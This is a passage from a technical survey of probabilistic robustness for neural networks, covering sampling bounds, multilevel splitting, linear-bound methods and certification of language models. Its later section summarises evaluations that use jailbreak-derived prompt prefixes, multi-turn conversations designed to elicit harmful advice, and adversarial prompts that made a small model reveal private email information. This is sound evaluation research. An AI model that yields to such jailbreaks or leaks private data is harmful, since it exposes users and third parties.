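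Wang, Webb and Rainforth advise choosing a noise distribution that gives some probability to every perturbation of concern, such as a heavy-tailed one if large changes are a worry, or random rotations if the camera may tilt. They don't expect it to match the real noise exactly. This advice is reasonable for training, where they found that noise stronger than the test noise generally works well. It is less helpful for estimating the risk in use, because the estimate depends on how much probability each perturbation gets.

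A result for one distribution can sometimes be carried over to another. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) gives a bound that amounts to

P_true(failure) ≤ K · P_uniform(failure) + w.

Here K is the largest ratio of the true density to the uniform density inside a box, and w is the true probability of landing outside the box. In the example, if the true density is never more than four times the uniform density and w = 0, the violation probability is at most about 1%. K can be far larger for images. If each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values independently has a density up to 10% above uniform, K can reach 1.1^3,072, or about 10^127. The bound is then useless unless the failure probability under uniform noise is below about 10^-127.

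### When nobody knows the distribution

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, object that the true distribution is rarely known, and that the usual Gaussian and uniform choices are only illustrations. Noise can also depend on the input. A camera sensor may be noisier in dark parts of a scene, and motion blur depends on an object's speed. They therefore define a set of admissible distributions and take the lowest probabilistic robustness over that set.

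This value is at most the probabilistic robustness under any single distribution in the set, and at least the worst-case answer, which is 1 if no perturbation causes a failure and 0 otherwise. It equals the worst-case answer if the set includes the distributions that put all their weight on one point, because if a counterexample exists, one of them puts all its weight there.

So uncertainty about which distribution to use becomes uncertainty about which set of distributions to allow. In the example with c = 1.99, the robustness is 0 if the set contains every distribution on the square, and 99.75% if it contains only uniform distributions over centred squares with r ≤ 1.

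In their experiments, Wang, Zhang and colleagues search mixtures of a few Gaussians for a noise distribution that causes many failures. A small neural network sets the mixture's parameters, and gradient steps adjust them to cause more failures while keeping the noise inside an L∞ ball. For a CIFAR-10 network at radius 16/255, the prediction stayed the same for 97.21% of uniform draws and 95.28% of Gaussian draws, but only 76.29% of draws from the learned distribution. AutoAttack changed the prediction for every image. These figures count only images that the network originally classified correctly.

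The paper calls the learned figure conservative, and it is far more cautious than the uniform one. But it isn't a lower bound on the true minimum, because the search can miss worse distributions. The paper's results suggest that this happened in one comparison, where the search reached 73.25% with noise that was independent of the image but only got down to 84.17% with noise that could depend on it. Allowing dependence can't raise the true minimum, because a distribution that is allowed to depend on the image can also ignore it.

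### Tolerances and tails

Many applications need a decision instead of a probability. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) set a tolerance ρ and accept a prediction if its violation probability is at most ρ. Their test score is the share of images that the network labels correctly with probability at least 1 − ρ under random perturbations.

The tolerance, like the distribution, can change how networks rank. Under uniform noise of radius 8/255, Robey and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network passed on 86.35% of test images at ρ = 0.1, and a network trained with a standard iterative attack passed on 83.18%. At ρ = 0.01 the order reversed, with the ordinary network at 79.17% and the attack-trained network at 82.32%. Mu and Lim (2025) complain in *Get Global Guarantees* that the tolerance is one more parameter to justify and that results for different tolerances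 are hard to compare.

A pass or fail result also doesn't show how close the prediction came to changing. To measure this, Robey and colleagues use the ρ-essential supremum of a loss, which is the smallest number u such that the loss exceeds u with probability at most ρ. In effect, it is the maximum loss after discarding the worst fraction ρ of the draws. If the loss is the negative margin, a ρ-essential supremum below zero guarantees that the violation probability is at most ρ.

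Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the average loss over the worst ρ of the draws. It is never smaller than the ρ-essential supremum, because every loss in that average is at least as large. For a tolerance ρ it equals the minimum over all numbers α of

α + E[max(0, loss − α)]/ρ.

This formula is convenient for training. The program samples perturbations, adjusts α by gradient steps, and then adjusts the network's weights to lower the formula's value. CVaR is the tightest convex upper bound on the ρ-essential supremum, which is much harder to optimize with gradient methods.

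All of these quantities have exact values in the example. Under uniform noise on the square, setting the failing fraction (3 − 2s + s²/4)/4 equal to ρ and solving for s gives s = 4 − 2√(1 + 4ρ), for ρ up to 0.75. Subtracting this from c gives the lowest margin once the worst ρ of the draws have been set aside. With c = 1.99:

| Quantity | Margin |
|---|---|
| No perturbation | 1.99 |
| Average over all draws | 1.32 |
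| Lowest, ignoring the worst 5% | 0.18 |
| Average over the worst 5% | 0.09 |
| Lowest, ignoring the worst 1% | 0.03 |
| Average over the worst 1% | 0.01 |
| Lowest anywhere in the square | −0.01 |

The average over the worst 1% of draws is positive even though about a quarter of them fail. CVaR can therefore show that at most 1% of draws fail, but not that none do.

Robey and colleagues also state that ρ = 1/2 gives the average loss if the perturbation distribution is symmetric. This isn't true in general, because symmetric noise can produce an asymmetric loss. In the example, the noise is symmetric, but the median margin is 1.45 and the average is 1.32.

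Even the average loss limits the violation probability. Cross-entropy loss is at least 0.69 whenever the prediction is wrong, so a violation probability of V makes the average loss at least 0.69·V. An average loss of 0.01 therefore means that at most about 1.4% of draws get the wrong label. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang et al.) gives a lower bound on probabilistic robustness using the divergence between two distributions. Most terms of that divergence cancel, which reduces the bound to the argument above.

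In PRBench's general formula, training methods of this kind apply a risk function to the loss under random perturbations of each training image, then minimise the average of the results over all images. The risk function can be the plain average, CVaR or entropic value-at-risk, which bounds the tail using exponentials of the loss.

### From one input to many

V describes a single input. To describe a whole network, Wang, Webb and Rainforth also average over inputs. They draw an input and its true label from the data, perturb the input at random, and take the probability that the network's prediction is wrong.

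Besides the averaging, this differs from V because it compares the perturbed prediction with the true label instead of the original prediction. A network that labels every picture a cat never changes its prediction, so V is zero for every input, but the average error is large. Papers differ in which comparison they use. Zhao takes the same average under almost the same name, "total statistical robustness", but compares the perturbed prediction with the original one. The meaning of a reported robustness of 95% therefore depends on which comparison the paper made.

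Averaging also hides how failures are spread across inputs. A network with a 1% chance of failure on every image has the same average failure rate as one that always fails on 1% of images and never on the rest. At a tolerance of 0.5%, the first network passes on no images and the second passes on 99% of them. The average does still limit how many inputs can have a high failure probability. If it is 1%, at most a fifth of inputs can have a failure probability of 5% or more, since otherwise they alone would push the average above 1%. Mu and Lim use this argument, known as Markov's inequality, to convert scores at a fixed tolerance into bounds on the average.

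Certified accuracy is also a lower bound on the average probability of a correct prediction under uniform noise, or any other noise confined to the region. Each image that is correct and certified contributes 1 to this average, and every other image contributes at least 0. The CNN-7 network with a certified accuracy of 66.04% at ε = 2/255 is therefore right at least 66.04% of the time, averaged over those test images, however the noise is distributed inside that ball. Its actual accuracy under noise may be much higher.

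Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, avoid choosing a perturbation distribution at all. They draw two inputs x and x′ from the distribution of real inputs and look only at pairs within distance δ of each other. The network is probabilistically robust in their sense if

P(‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ k·‖x′ − x‖, given that ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ) ≥ 1 − ε,

where f(x) is the vector of output scores and ε is a small failure probability, not a radius. This covers the whole input distribution, and it ignores perturbed inputs that would never occur in practice.

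The condition limits how fast the scores change, but the label can still change. In the example network, no score ever changes by more than twice the L∞ distance between two inputs. So with k = 2 the condition holds for every pair, even when c = 1.99 and the prediction changes within the square. Conclusions about labels also require the margin. If each score changes by at most kδ, the margin changes by at most 2kδ, so a prediction with a larger margin cannot change.

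The definition is also difficult to apply to images, because it depends on pairs that rarely turn up in a sample. Two randomly chosen photographs are almost never within a few brightness steps of each other at every pixel. Mangal, Nori and Orso proposed an algorithm that looks for violating pairs directly, but had not yet tested it on real networks.

### Certificates and zero probabilities

If a prediction is certified over a region, the failure indicator is zero at every point in that region. The violation probability is therefore zero for every distribution confined to the region.

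A certificate can also bound V for Gaussian noise, even though such noise isn't confined to any ball. The prediction can fail only if the noise leaves the certified region, so V is at most the probability that it does. Suppose a CIFAR-10 prediction is certified for an L∞ ball of radius ε, and each of the 3,072 input values receives independent Gaussian noise with mean zero. If the standard deviation is ε/5, the noise leaves the ball about 0.18% of the time, so V is at most about 0.18%. At ε/4, the bound rises to about 18%.

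The reverse implication is also weaker, because a violation probability of exactly zero means only that any failures have a total probability of zero. Webb and colleagues nevertheless equate it with a formally verified network. The probability can be zero because the distribution never samples the failures, as with the smaller square in the example. It can also be zero because the failures have no volume, like the single tied point in the disc of radius 1 when c = 2. On the square with the same c and r = 1, the two classes tie along the whole side d1 = 1, which has no area either.

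The mathematical names for the two notions are supremum and essential supremum. The supremum of a loss is the smallest number that is at least as large as the loss at every point. The essential supremum is the smallest number that is at least as large as the loss everywhere except on a set of probability zero, which makes it the ρ-essential supremum with ρ = 0. In the example of the tie along the side, if the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the supremum is 1 because failures exist, but the essential supremum under uniform noise is 0. If the loss is the negative margin instead, both are 0, because points just inside the square come arbitrarily close to a tie.

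This second case is typical of continuous losses. Any failure other than a tie has a patch of failing inputs around it, so if the distribution gives every patch positive probability, V = 0 rules out all failures except ties. Image files take finitely many values, so a distribution can give every image in the region positive probability. V = 0 then rules out ties too and is equivalent to a certificate for those images.

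In practice, it is hard to confirm that V is zero, because a sample without failures is also consistent with a small positive value.

### Four places for a probability

Mu and Lim point out that the word "probabilistic" is ambiguous in this field. A robustness claim can involve chance in at least four ways:

| What is random | What is fixed | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| The perturbation | The network and the input | At most 1% of random perturbations change this prediction |
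| The test input | The network and the radius | At most 1% of confident predictions have a counterexample within this radius |
| The certifier's samples | The network and the quantity being bounded | The procedure gives a wrong bound in at most 1% of runs |
| The weights | The input and the region | At least 99% of the networks drawn keep their prediction over the whole region |

In *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025) sample a large number of inputs. For each one, they record the network's confidence (the softmax probability of the predicted class) and the distance to the nearest counterexample that an existing tool finds. If no sampled input with confidence above a chosen level has a counterexample within a chosen radius, they conclude that such inputs are rare among test inputs in general.

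One setting requires 989,534 images. These support the conclusion that fewer than 1% of sufficiently confident inputs have a counterexample within the radius. The procedure has at most a 1% chance of drawing a sample that leads to a wrong conclusion. Neither percentage is a probability over random perturbations, since a single counterexample counts against an input however unlikely it is. The required number of images doesn't depend on the number of pixels or classes, because the argument uses only two numbers for each image, a confidence and a distance.

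The guarantee depends on how accurately the distance to the nearest counterexample is measured. Blohm and colleagues used a certifier for some networks and an attack for others, and an attack can miss the nearest counterexample. The sampled images must also resemble those in actual use. If the two distributions differ by at most Λ in total variation, meaning that no event's probability differs by more than Λ, the 1% in the setting above becomes (0.0001 + Λ)/(0.01 − Λ). This is about 12% with Λ = 0.001. With Λ = 0.005 it exceeds 100%, so there is no guarantee. Blohm and colleagues made their samples by adding Gaussian noise to validation images, which probably differ somewhat from images in actual use. Even so, results on separate test images were consistent with the guarantee in 211 of 230 runs.

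An unlucky sample can also mislead someone who is estimating the violation probability, V, of a single prediction. For a fixed network, input and distribution, V is a fixed number, even if nobody knows it. If someone reports that V is below 1% "with 99% confidence", the 99% refers to the procedure, which would give a valid bound in at least 99% of repeated runs. More samples can raise the confidence to 99.9%, but they don't make the network more robust.

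In a Bayesian neural network, the weights have a probability distribution that reflects what the training data leave uncertain. In *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker, Patane and colleagues use "probabilistic robustness" to mean the probability that a network drawn from this distribution gives a safe output at every point of the region. For each set of weights, checking this is the ordinary worst-case problem. They check boxes of weights at once, using interval bounds in which both the inputs and the weights vary, and add up the probabilities of the boxes that are provably safe. The sum is a guaranteed lower bound on probabilistic robustness, so it needs no confidence level.

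Probabilistic robustness differs from decision robustness, which concerns the label chosen after averaging the softmax probabilities over the distribution of weights. Suppose that in the example network c is 3 with probability 0.9 and 1.9 with probability 0.1, and that r = 1. The prediction holds on the whole square when c = 3 but not when c = 1.9, so the probabilistic robustness is 0.9. At the worst points of the square, the two networks give class A probabilities of 0.73 and 0.48. The weighted average is 0.71, so the averaged prediction is A everywhere in the square, even though a randomly drawn network has a 0.1 probability of having a counterexample there.

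## Estimating and bounding the probability of a changed prediction

For the example network, simple geometry gives the violation probability V exactly. Real networks have too many affine pieces for this calculation, but anyone who can run a network can estimate V by drawing random perturbations and finding the fraction that change the prediction.

### Plain sampling and exact binomial bounds

If n independent draws produce k failures, the natural estimate of V is k/n. The count k follows a binomial distribution regardless of the network's architecture or the number of pixels in the image. An upper bound on V at confidence level 1 − δ is the largest value of V for which k or fewer failures would occur with probability at least δ. Clopper and Pearson published this method in 1934. It guarantees the stated confidence level because it uses the exact binomial distribution instead of an approximation.

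When no draw fails, the calculation is short. All n draws leave the prediction unchanged with probability (1 − V)^n, and setting this equal to δ gives the bound

V ≤ 1 − δ^(1/n), which is roughly ln(1/δ)/n.

At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so 3,000 draws without a failure give an upper bound of about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. A network with a violation probability of 0.1% would still produce no failures in 3,000 draws one time in twenty, so the bound isn't zero.

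In the example with c = 1.99, V is 0.25% under uniform noise on the square. The chance that 1,000 draws all miss the failing strip is 0.9975^1000, or about 8%. Someone with such a sample could correctly report that V is below 0.3%, but not that the prediction never changes. A more typical sample contains two or three failures. Three failures give an estimate of 0.3% and a 95% upper bound of 0.77%.

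Checking a loose tolerance takes few samples. If 180 random draws all leave the prediction unchanged, one can say with 99.99% confidence that V, the probability of a changed prediction, is below 5%. Showing that V is below one in a million takes three million such draws, even at 95% confidence.

The method also requires choosing n before looking at the results. If someone recomputes the bound after every draw and stops once it looks good enough, the stated confidence no longer holds, because they will sometimes stop when the sample happens to contain unusually few changed predictions.

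### Multilevel splitting

Suppose V, the probability of a changed prediction, is one in a billion. To estimate it to within about 10%, plain sampling needs around 100 changed predictions, or about 100 billion draws. Webb and colleagues instead use multilevel splitting, a technique from 1951 that replaces the rare event with a sequence of events, each common given the one before.

The technique sets a falling series of levels for the margin m, ending at zero: L1 > L2 > … > LK = 0. A perturbation that brings the margin down to zero has also brought it below every earlier level, so

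V = P(m ≤ L1) × P(m ≤ L2 | m ≤ L1) × … × P(m ≤ 0 | m ≤ L(K−1)).

Each factor is large enough to estimate from a modest sample. In the adaptive version, the algorithm picks the levels as it goes:

1. Draw N perturbations from the perturbation distribution and compute the margin for each.
2. Set the next level so that a chosen fraction of the points, such as a tenth, have margins at or below it. If that level would be below zero, use zero.
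3. Multiply the running estimate of V by the share of points that reach the level, and discard the rest.
4. Resample from the survivors, with replacement, until there are N points again. Many of these are duplicates.
5. Move each point by a series of small random steps. Reject any step that takes the margin back above the level, and accept the others at a rate that preserves the perturbation distribution. For uniform noise and symmetric steps, this means accepting every step that stays in the region and below the level.
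6. Return to step 2 with the new points, and stop once the level is zero.

The random moves in step 5 form a Markov chain, meaning that each position depends only on the one before. These moves spread out the duplicates so that the points again look like independent draws from the part of the region below the current level.

In the example with c = 1.99, a tenth of uniform draws have a margin below 0.36, and a tenth of those have a margin below 0.03. A quarter of the points below 0.03 have a margin of zero or less. Multiplying these fractions gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.25%, the correct probability. With 1,000 points, about 250 fail in the last round, while 1,000 plain draws would produce two or three failures.

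This process would never end for a prediction that cannot change, because the levels would keep approaching the smallest margin without reaching zero. Webb and colleagues therefore set a threshold, P_min. The running estimate can only fall, so once it drops below P_min, the algorithm stops and returns zero.

The first test used a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verifiers had already shown that 172 of the 500 properties in the dataset have a counterexample and the other 328 do not. With 10,000 points and 1,000 steps per point at each level, splitting found a counterexample for all 172 and estimated a probability of zero for the other 328. Plain sampling with 10 billion draws found no counterexample for eight of the properties where they are rarest. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, and a typical plain sampling run took about 3 minutes.

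The image experiments used fully connected MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, and uniform noise in L∞ balls of various sizes. The estimates matched those from 5 billion plain draws wherever failures were common enough for plain sampling to work. CIFAR-10 needed more steps per point than MNIST for similar accuracy. Another experiment used a CIFAR-100 network with about two million weights, for which memory limited the method to 300 points. The estimates still agreed with plain sampling, and each took 5 to 15 minutes, compared with about an hour for plain sampling.

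In another experiment, they tracked an MNIST network during certified training for radii up to 0.1. They set P_min to e^−250, or about 10^−109, which is too small for plain sampling to reach. The training made the network more robust at radius 0.2, but at 0.3 its robustness began to decline after about 20 passes through the data. The certifier used in training ran out of memory at both radii.

If the algorithm returns a positive number, it has found at least one counterexample. A result of zero is much weaker evidence. Webb and colleagues point out that any estimate the algorithm would eventually have produced is guaranteed to be below P_min, but V itself may not be. The estimate is unbiased only if the points at every level are perfect samples, which real Markov chains don't produce.

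Suppose the failures fill a millionth of the region, in a pocket whose surroundings have ordinary margins. The first 10,000 points have a 99% chance of all missing the pocket. The later rounds then move toward smaller margins elsewhere, and the algorithm may report a probability of 10^−109 when the true value is 10^−6. A binomial bound from 10,000 draws with no failures could show only that the probability is below about 0.03%, but it would hold at its stated confidence wherever the failures were.

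Zhao's table of 15 estimators includes a faster variant of splitting and another that uses the network's gradients to guide the random steps. Better steps make the points less likely to get stuck, but an estimate of zero still doesn't prove that the probability is zero.

### Linear bounds and random noise: PROVEN

It is also possible to bound V without sampling at all. Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, start with the linear bounds that a certifier such as CROWN already computes. For every perturbation d in the L∞ ball of radius ε, these guarantee that

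margin ≥ μ + a1·d1 + … + an·dn,

where μ is the bound's value at the original input. The prediction can fail only where the right-hand side is zero or negative, so the probability of that event is an upper bound on V.

In the worst case, every di has size ε and the least favourable sign, so a certificate needs μ > ε(|a1| + … + |an|). Random changes partly cancel. If the di are independent, symmetric around zero and never larger than ε, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about sums of bounded random variables, gives

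V ≤ exp(−μ² / (2ε²(a1² + … + an²))) when μ ≥ 0.

This covers one competing class. With ten classes there are nine such bounds, and V is at most their sum.

For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 coefficients of equal size a, the worst-case certificate needs μ to be above 3,072·aε. To keep the failure probability against one class below 0.01%, about 238·aε is enough. One might therefore expect the radius to grow almost thirteenfold, but the actual gains were much smaller. The table gives averages over ten images, using CROWN's bounds:

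| Network | Worst-case radius | Radius at 99.99% | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 20 neurons | 0.02746 | 0.04912 | 78.9% |
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.03158 | 0.05560 | 76.1% |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 | 0.00962 | 0.01288 | 33.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers of 2,048 | 0.00228 | 0.00264 | 15.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 | 0.00189 | 0.00209 | 10.6% |

This happens because μ and the coefficients change with ε. A larger ball makes more neurons unstable and the relaxation looser, so μ falls, and once it is negative the inequality gives no useful bound. On the five-layer CIFAR-10 network, lowering the required probability from 99.99% to 5% raised the radius only from 0.00264 to 0.00265. The radius there is limited almost entirely by the quality of the linear bounds.

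The 99.99% that Weng and colleagues call a confidence is a probability over the noise. Their calculation uses no random samples, so it needs no confidence level.

Their treatment of Gaussian noise is less convincing. They limit the standard deviation to a third of the ball's radius, because the linear bounds hold only inside the ball, and argue that 99.7% of the noise then stays inside. But that figure applies to a single pixel. With independent noise at this limit on all 784 pixels of an MNIST image, at least one pixel leaves its range about 88% of the time.

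### Adding up the cases: BaB-prob

On the example network with c = 1.99, a single set of linear bounds gives a loose upper bound on V. With DeepPoly's relaxation, the lower bound on the margin is −0.01 − d1, which is zero or negative whenever d1 ≥ −0.01. Under uniform noise, d1 is in that range 50.5% of the time, so the upper bound on V is 50.5%, about 200 times the true value.

*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) improves such bounds with branch and bound. It splits unstable neurons as an ordinary certifier does, but adds up probabilities across the cases instead of requiring every case to be safe. In each case, the lower bound on the margin gives an upper bound on the probability of failure, and the upper bound on the margin gives a lower bound on that probability. The algorithm next splits the case with the largest gap between these probability bounds.

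For the example, the bounds on V develop like this:

| Splits so far | V is at least | V is at most |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50.5% |
| Sign of d1 + d2 | 0.001% | 17.0% |
| Also the sign of d1 − d2, where d1 + d2 ≥ 0 | 0.2500% | 0.2525% |
| Also the sign of d1 − d2, where d1 + d2 ≤ 0 | 0.2506% | 0.2506% |

After two splits, the answer is accurate enough for almost any purpose. If the question is whether V is below 1%, the algorithm can stop there. Wang and Tsiotras prove that for ReLU networks the algorithm always finishes with a correct answer.

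The proof assumes the algorithm can compute the probability of each case. In the example, these probabilities are areas of simple shapes. In 3,072 dimensions, each case is a region defined by many linear inequalities, and its probability under Gaussian noise is slow to compute. The experiments therefore estimate the probabilities by sampling, with a confidence above 99.99% on nearly all problems.

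The experiments ask whether a prediction survives small Gaussian noise with probability at least 95%, and allow two minutes per query. One version of BaB-prob splits neurons layer by layer, and the other picks them with a score adapted from ordinary certifiers. PV, another branch-and-bound tool, splits the range of the inputs instead of the neurons. The table shows the share of queries that each method settled:

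| Networks | Inputs | PROVEN | PV | BaB-prob, by layer | BaB-prob, by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 layers of 256 neurons | 784 | 23.3% | 23.3% | 100% | 86.7% |
| MNIST, 10 layers of 1,024 | 784 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 56.7% | 20.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 convolutional layers, 16 channels | 3,072 | 86.7% | 26.7% | 96.7% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers, 32 channels | 3,072 | 3.3% | 0% | 13.3% | 33.3% |
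| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10.2% | 92.5% | 48.4% | 47.9% |
| safeNLP | 30 | 35.3% | 41.5% | 99.1% | 99.8% |

Splitting the inputs works best for ACAS Xu, which has only five inputs. It is infeasible for images: halving each input's range once for an image with 3,072 input values would give 2^3,072 boxes. PROVEN settles fewer queries but takes only a few hundredths of a second on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks.

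These results are good for analytical methods, but plain sampling can do the same task easily. The 180 clean draws mentioned earlier would be enough to answer a query at the same 95% threshold and 99.99% confidence, on a network of any size. A probability close to the threshold would take more draws, but each draw only requires running the network once. The case for BaB-prob is stronger when it can compute the probabilities exactly, since its answer then needs no confidence level, or when the tolerance is so small that sampling would take billions of draws.

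### Rotations, blur and changes of colour: PRoA

Sampling also makes it easy to change the kind of perturbation. *PRoA* (Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend, 2022) tests "functional perturbations", in which a function with a few parameters transforms the whole image. For a rotation, the program draws a random angle, rotates the image and runs the network. Unlike DeepPoly, it doesn't have to enclose the set of rotated images in a box.

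PRoA accepts an image if it can show that at most 5% of the random changes make the network fail. It doesn't fix the number of draws in advance. After n draws, it computes an error margin

e = √[(0.6·ln(log₁.₁ n + 1) + ln(24/δ)/1.8) / n],

which comes from a version of Hoeffding's inequality that stays valid however the program decides when to stop. If the observed pass rate minus e is at least 95%, the image is certified. If the pass rate plus e is below 95%, PRoA rejects it. Otherwise it keeps drawing, up to a limit.

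PRoA can stop sampling at any time, but this requires more samples. At δ = 10^−4, it needs about 3,800 draws without a failure to certify an image, while a binomial bound with a fixed sample size needs 180. Most of the difference arises because Hoeffding's inequality does not give a tighter bound when failures are rare.

PRoA also requires more than an unchanged label for a pass. Every class's probability must change by less than half the gap between the top two. Suppose the network gives three classes probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so half the gap is 0.15. If a rotation changes these to 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, PRoA counts a failure, even though the label is the same and its probability has risen. The test can therefore reject images whose label changes far less often than the 5% tolerance allows.

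The table shows results for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at δ = 10^−4. Grid search tries settings across the whole range and looks for any that fails. The first three columns of figures are for an ordinarily trained network, and the last is for one trained on attacked images:

| Change | Accuracy under grid search | Certified by PRoA | Accuracy under random changes | Certified, attack-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
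| Rotation up to 35° | 26.9% | 32.0% | 76.8% | 15.4% |
| Shift up to 30% | 62.8% | 79.4% | 89.6% | 61.7% |
| Brightness and contrast up to 30% | 72.6% | 84.1% | 92.7% | 35.7% |
| Saturation up to 30% | 92.3% | 96.4% | 93.9% | 80.3% |
| Gaussian blur | 1.0% | 3.4% | 18.1% | 18.8% |

Training against small pixel changes made the network less stable under every perturbation here except blur. The ordinary network correctly classifies 76.8% of randomly rotated images, but only 32% of images pass PRoA's test, so for many images the network must fail at close to or more than 5% of the angles. The saturation result is higher than the network's accuracy, probably because PRoA compares each output with the original prediction and so also certifies images that the network consistently misclassifies.

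PRoA also runs on large networks. With δ = 10^−4, it certified a standard 50-layer network under rotation on 57.8% of 500 ImageNet photographs. These are the images that passed by the paper's own definition, although its text describes them as the ones that would fail. Because the error probability δ applies to each verdict separately, the chance that at least one of the 500 is wrong could be as high as 5%. At the stricter δ = 10^−10, PRoA certified 54% of the images, using an average of 5,820 draws and 16 seconds per image. A vision transformer, which runs more slowly, took about 50 seconds per image.

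The same kind of test works when the output isn't a class label. Zhao mentions a study of text-to-image models that changes random characters in a prompt and compares the images generated before and after.

### Conformal bounds in current verifiers

Some tools built for worst-case proofs now also offer a sampling method. Ladner and colleagues list two in the 2026 competition, NNV and its Python successor n2v, both from Vanderbilt University. NNV's developers say their conformal method handles large networks and inputs better, but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

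Conformal prediction rests on a symmetry argument. If 1,000 perturbations are drawn independently from the same distribution, each is equally likely to have the lowest margin, so the chance that the last one falls below the other 999 is at most 1 in 1,000. This holds for any network and any distribution. That chance is an average over all possible sets of 999 draws, so a positive lowest margin in one set does not show that the prediction changes with a probability of at most 0.1%.

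But the 0.1% is an average over all possible samples of 999, and an unlucky sample can leave a larger failure probability. A claim about V that allows for this also needs a confidence level. For 999 clean draws, the 95% bound is 0.3%, the same as the binomial method gives. Conformal methods are more useful when the output is a list of numbers and the user wants a range that will contain most future outputs. They can't justify a verdict that a property holds in the competition's sense.

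### Certificates for language models

Gagandeep Singh, one of DeepPoly's designers, now leads a group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign that applies binomial bounds to language models. The group calls the results certificates, although they are confidence intervals and not proofs over a region. *Quantitative Certification of Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) gives two reasons for the change of method. Certifiers like DeepPoly need access to a model's weights and don't scale to large language models. A yes-or-no certificate would also nearly always be negative, because some of the many possible prompts will always produce a bad answer.

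The distributions in these papers are usually over different prompts rather than small changes to a single prompt. *Certifying Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2024) builds its distributions from knowledge graphs, databases that link entities such as drugs and diseases by labelled relations. A program picks a random path through the graph and turns it into a question whose answer is the path's last entity. One template asks which drug treats one disease but is unsafe for patients with another. The prompt also contains text about each entity on the path, sometimes in shuffled order, and distracting text about a related entity that isn't the answer.

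The program then draws n prompts independently, counts the correct answers and computes a Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability of a correct answer. It needs only the model's replies, so it also works for models that companies offer only through an interface. The tests covered nine kinds of medical question and 50 sets of general questions, each set starting from a fixed entity in a graph based on Wikipedia. The models included Llama 3.2, Phi-3, Gemini 1.5 and GPT-4o.

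Larger models did better, and distracting or shuffled text consistently lowered performance. An early workshop version, *Quantitative Certification of Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs*, had already found that Llama, Vicuna and Mistral models improved with size. The final version, *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models* (2026), presents the intervals as a way to rank models. If two models' 95% intervals don't overlap, their ranking holds with at least 90% confidence.

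The interval accounts only for random sampling error, not for an unrealistic set of questions or mistakes in the program that marks the answers. In this work, the program marks a reply correct if it matches any listed name for the answer, so it would mark a right answer wrong if the reply used an unlisted name. Drawing more prompts would not fix this error.

*Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to differences in how a model responds about different demographic groups. It puts a random prefix in front of the prompts and bounds the probability that the set of responses is unbiased. The prefixes are random strings of tokens, mixtures of known jailbreaks (texts written to get around a model's safety training), or jailbreaks with noise added to their embeddings. They take little compute to produce, but the bounds still exposed weaknesses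 in leading models of the time. The third kind is closest to the perturbations in the rest of this literature because it adds noise around a fixed point.

By 2025 the group had written separate programs for several such properties, and a mistake in any of them could invalidate the statistics. For example, asking 100 prompts ten times each doesn't give 1,000 independent prompts. To prevent such mistakes, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Lumos*, designed a small programming language for describing prompt distributions, which ensures that draws are independent and come from the same distribution. Its programs sample pieces of a graph and turn them into text, or pass them to other tools that produce images.

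One Lumos program reproduces an earlier test of long conversations using a graph. Each node is a question meant to elicit harmful advice, and edges join questions with similar meanings. A random path through the graph gives a conversation that stays on topic without repeating a question. The model fails if it gives a harmful answer at any turn, so the failure probability applies to the whole conversation rather than a single reply. Lumos can also express earlier tests of whether an AI agent selects the right tool.

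In the first of two new applications, Qwen-VL, a model that answers questions about images, gave incorrect and unsafe responses with a probability of at least 90% for driving scenes with a right turn in the rain. The individual runs also provide concrete examples of failure. In one, another model, Llava, advised driving on despite a road barrier right in front of the car. The second application found, with 95% confidence, that a version of Qwen-3 with four billion parameters has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under a distribution of adversarial prompts. These models are small or have since been superseded, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

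The email result combines sampling with a deterministic method. A language model usually chooses its words at random, so the same prompt can cause a leak one time and not another. For each sampled prompt, a verifier called Beaver gives guarantees about the model's whole distribution of possible replies, so the confidence level is needed only for the choice of prompts. The 24% still depends on how the researchers built their adversarial prompts, and someone who searches for the most effective prompt instead of drawing one at random may succeed far more often.

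## Why a tiny failure probability can coexist with a nearby counterexample

Random perturbations may change a prediction less than once in a billion draws, while an attack finds a counterexample almost at once. Both results can be right. Even a linear classifier behaves this way if it has enough input dimensions.

### A linear classifier with 3,072 inputs

Take an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image and suppose that the margin is an affine function of it. After a perturbation d, the margin is

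m = m₀ + w₁d₁ + … + w₃₀₇₂d₃₀₇₂,

where m₀ is the margin at the original image and every weight is either a or −a. Each entry of d can range over [−ε, ε].

As in the PROVEN example, the margin falls by 3,072·aε when every entry of the perturbation has its full size and the least favourable sign. An opponent can find this perturbation without searching, because the gradient of the margin gives the signs.

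If each entry is drawn independently and uniformly from [−ε, ε], each term has mean zero and variance a²ε²/3, so the sum has a standard deviation of aε·√(3,072/3) = 32·aε. The worst perturbation therefore moves the margin by 3,072/32 = 96 of these standard deviations. With d inputs, the number is √(3d).

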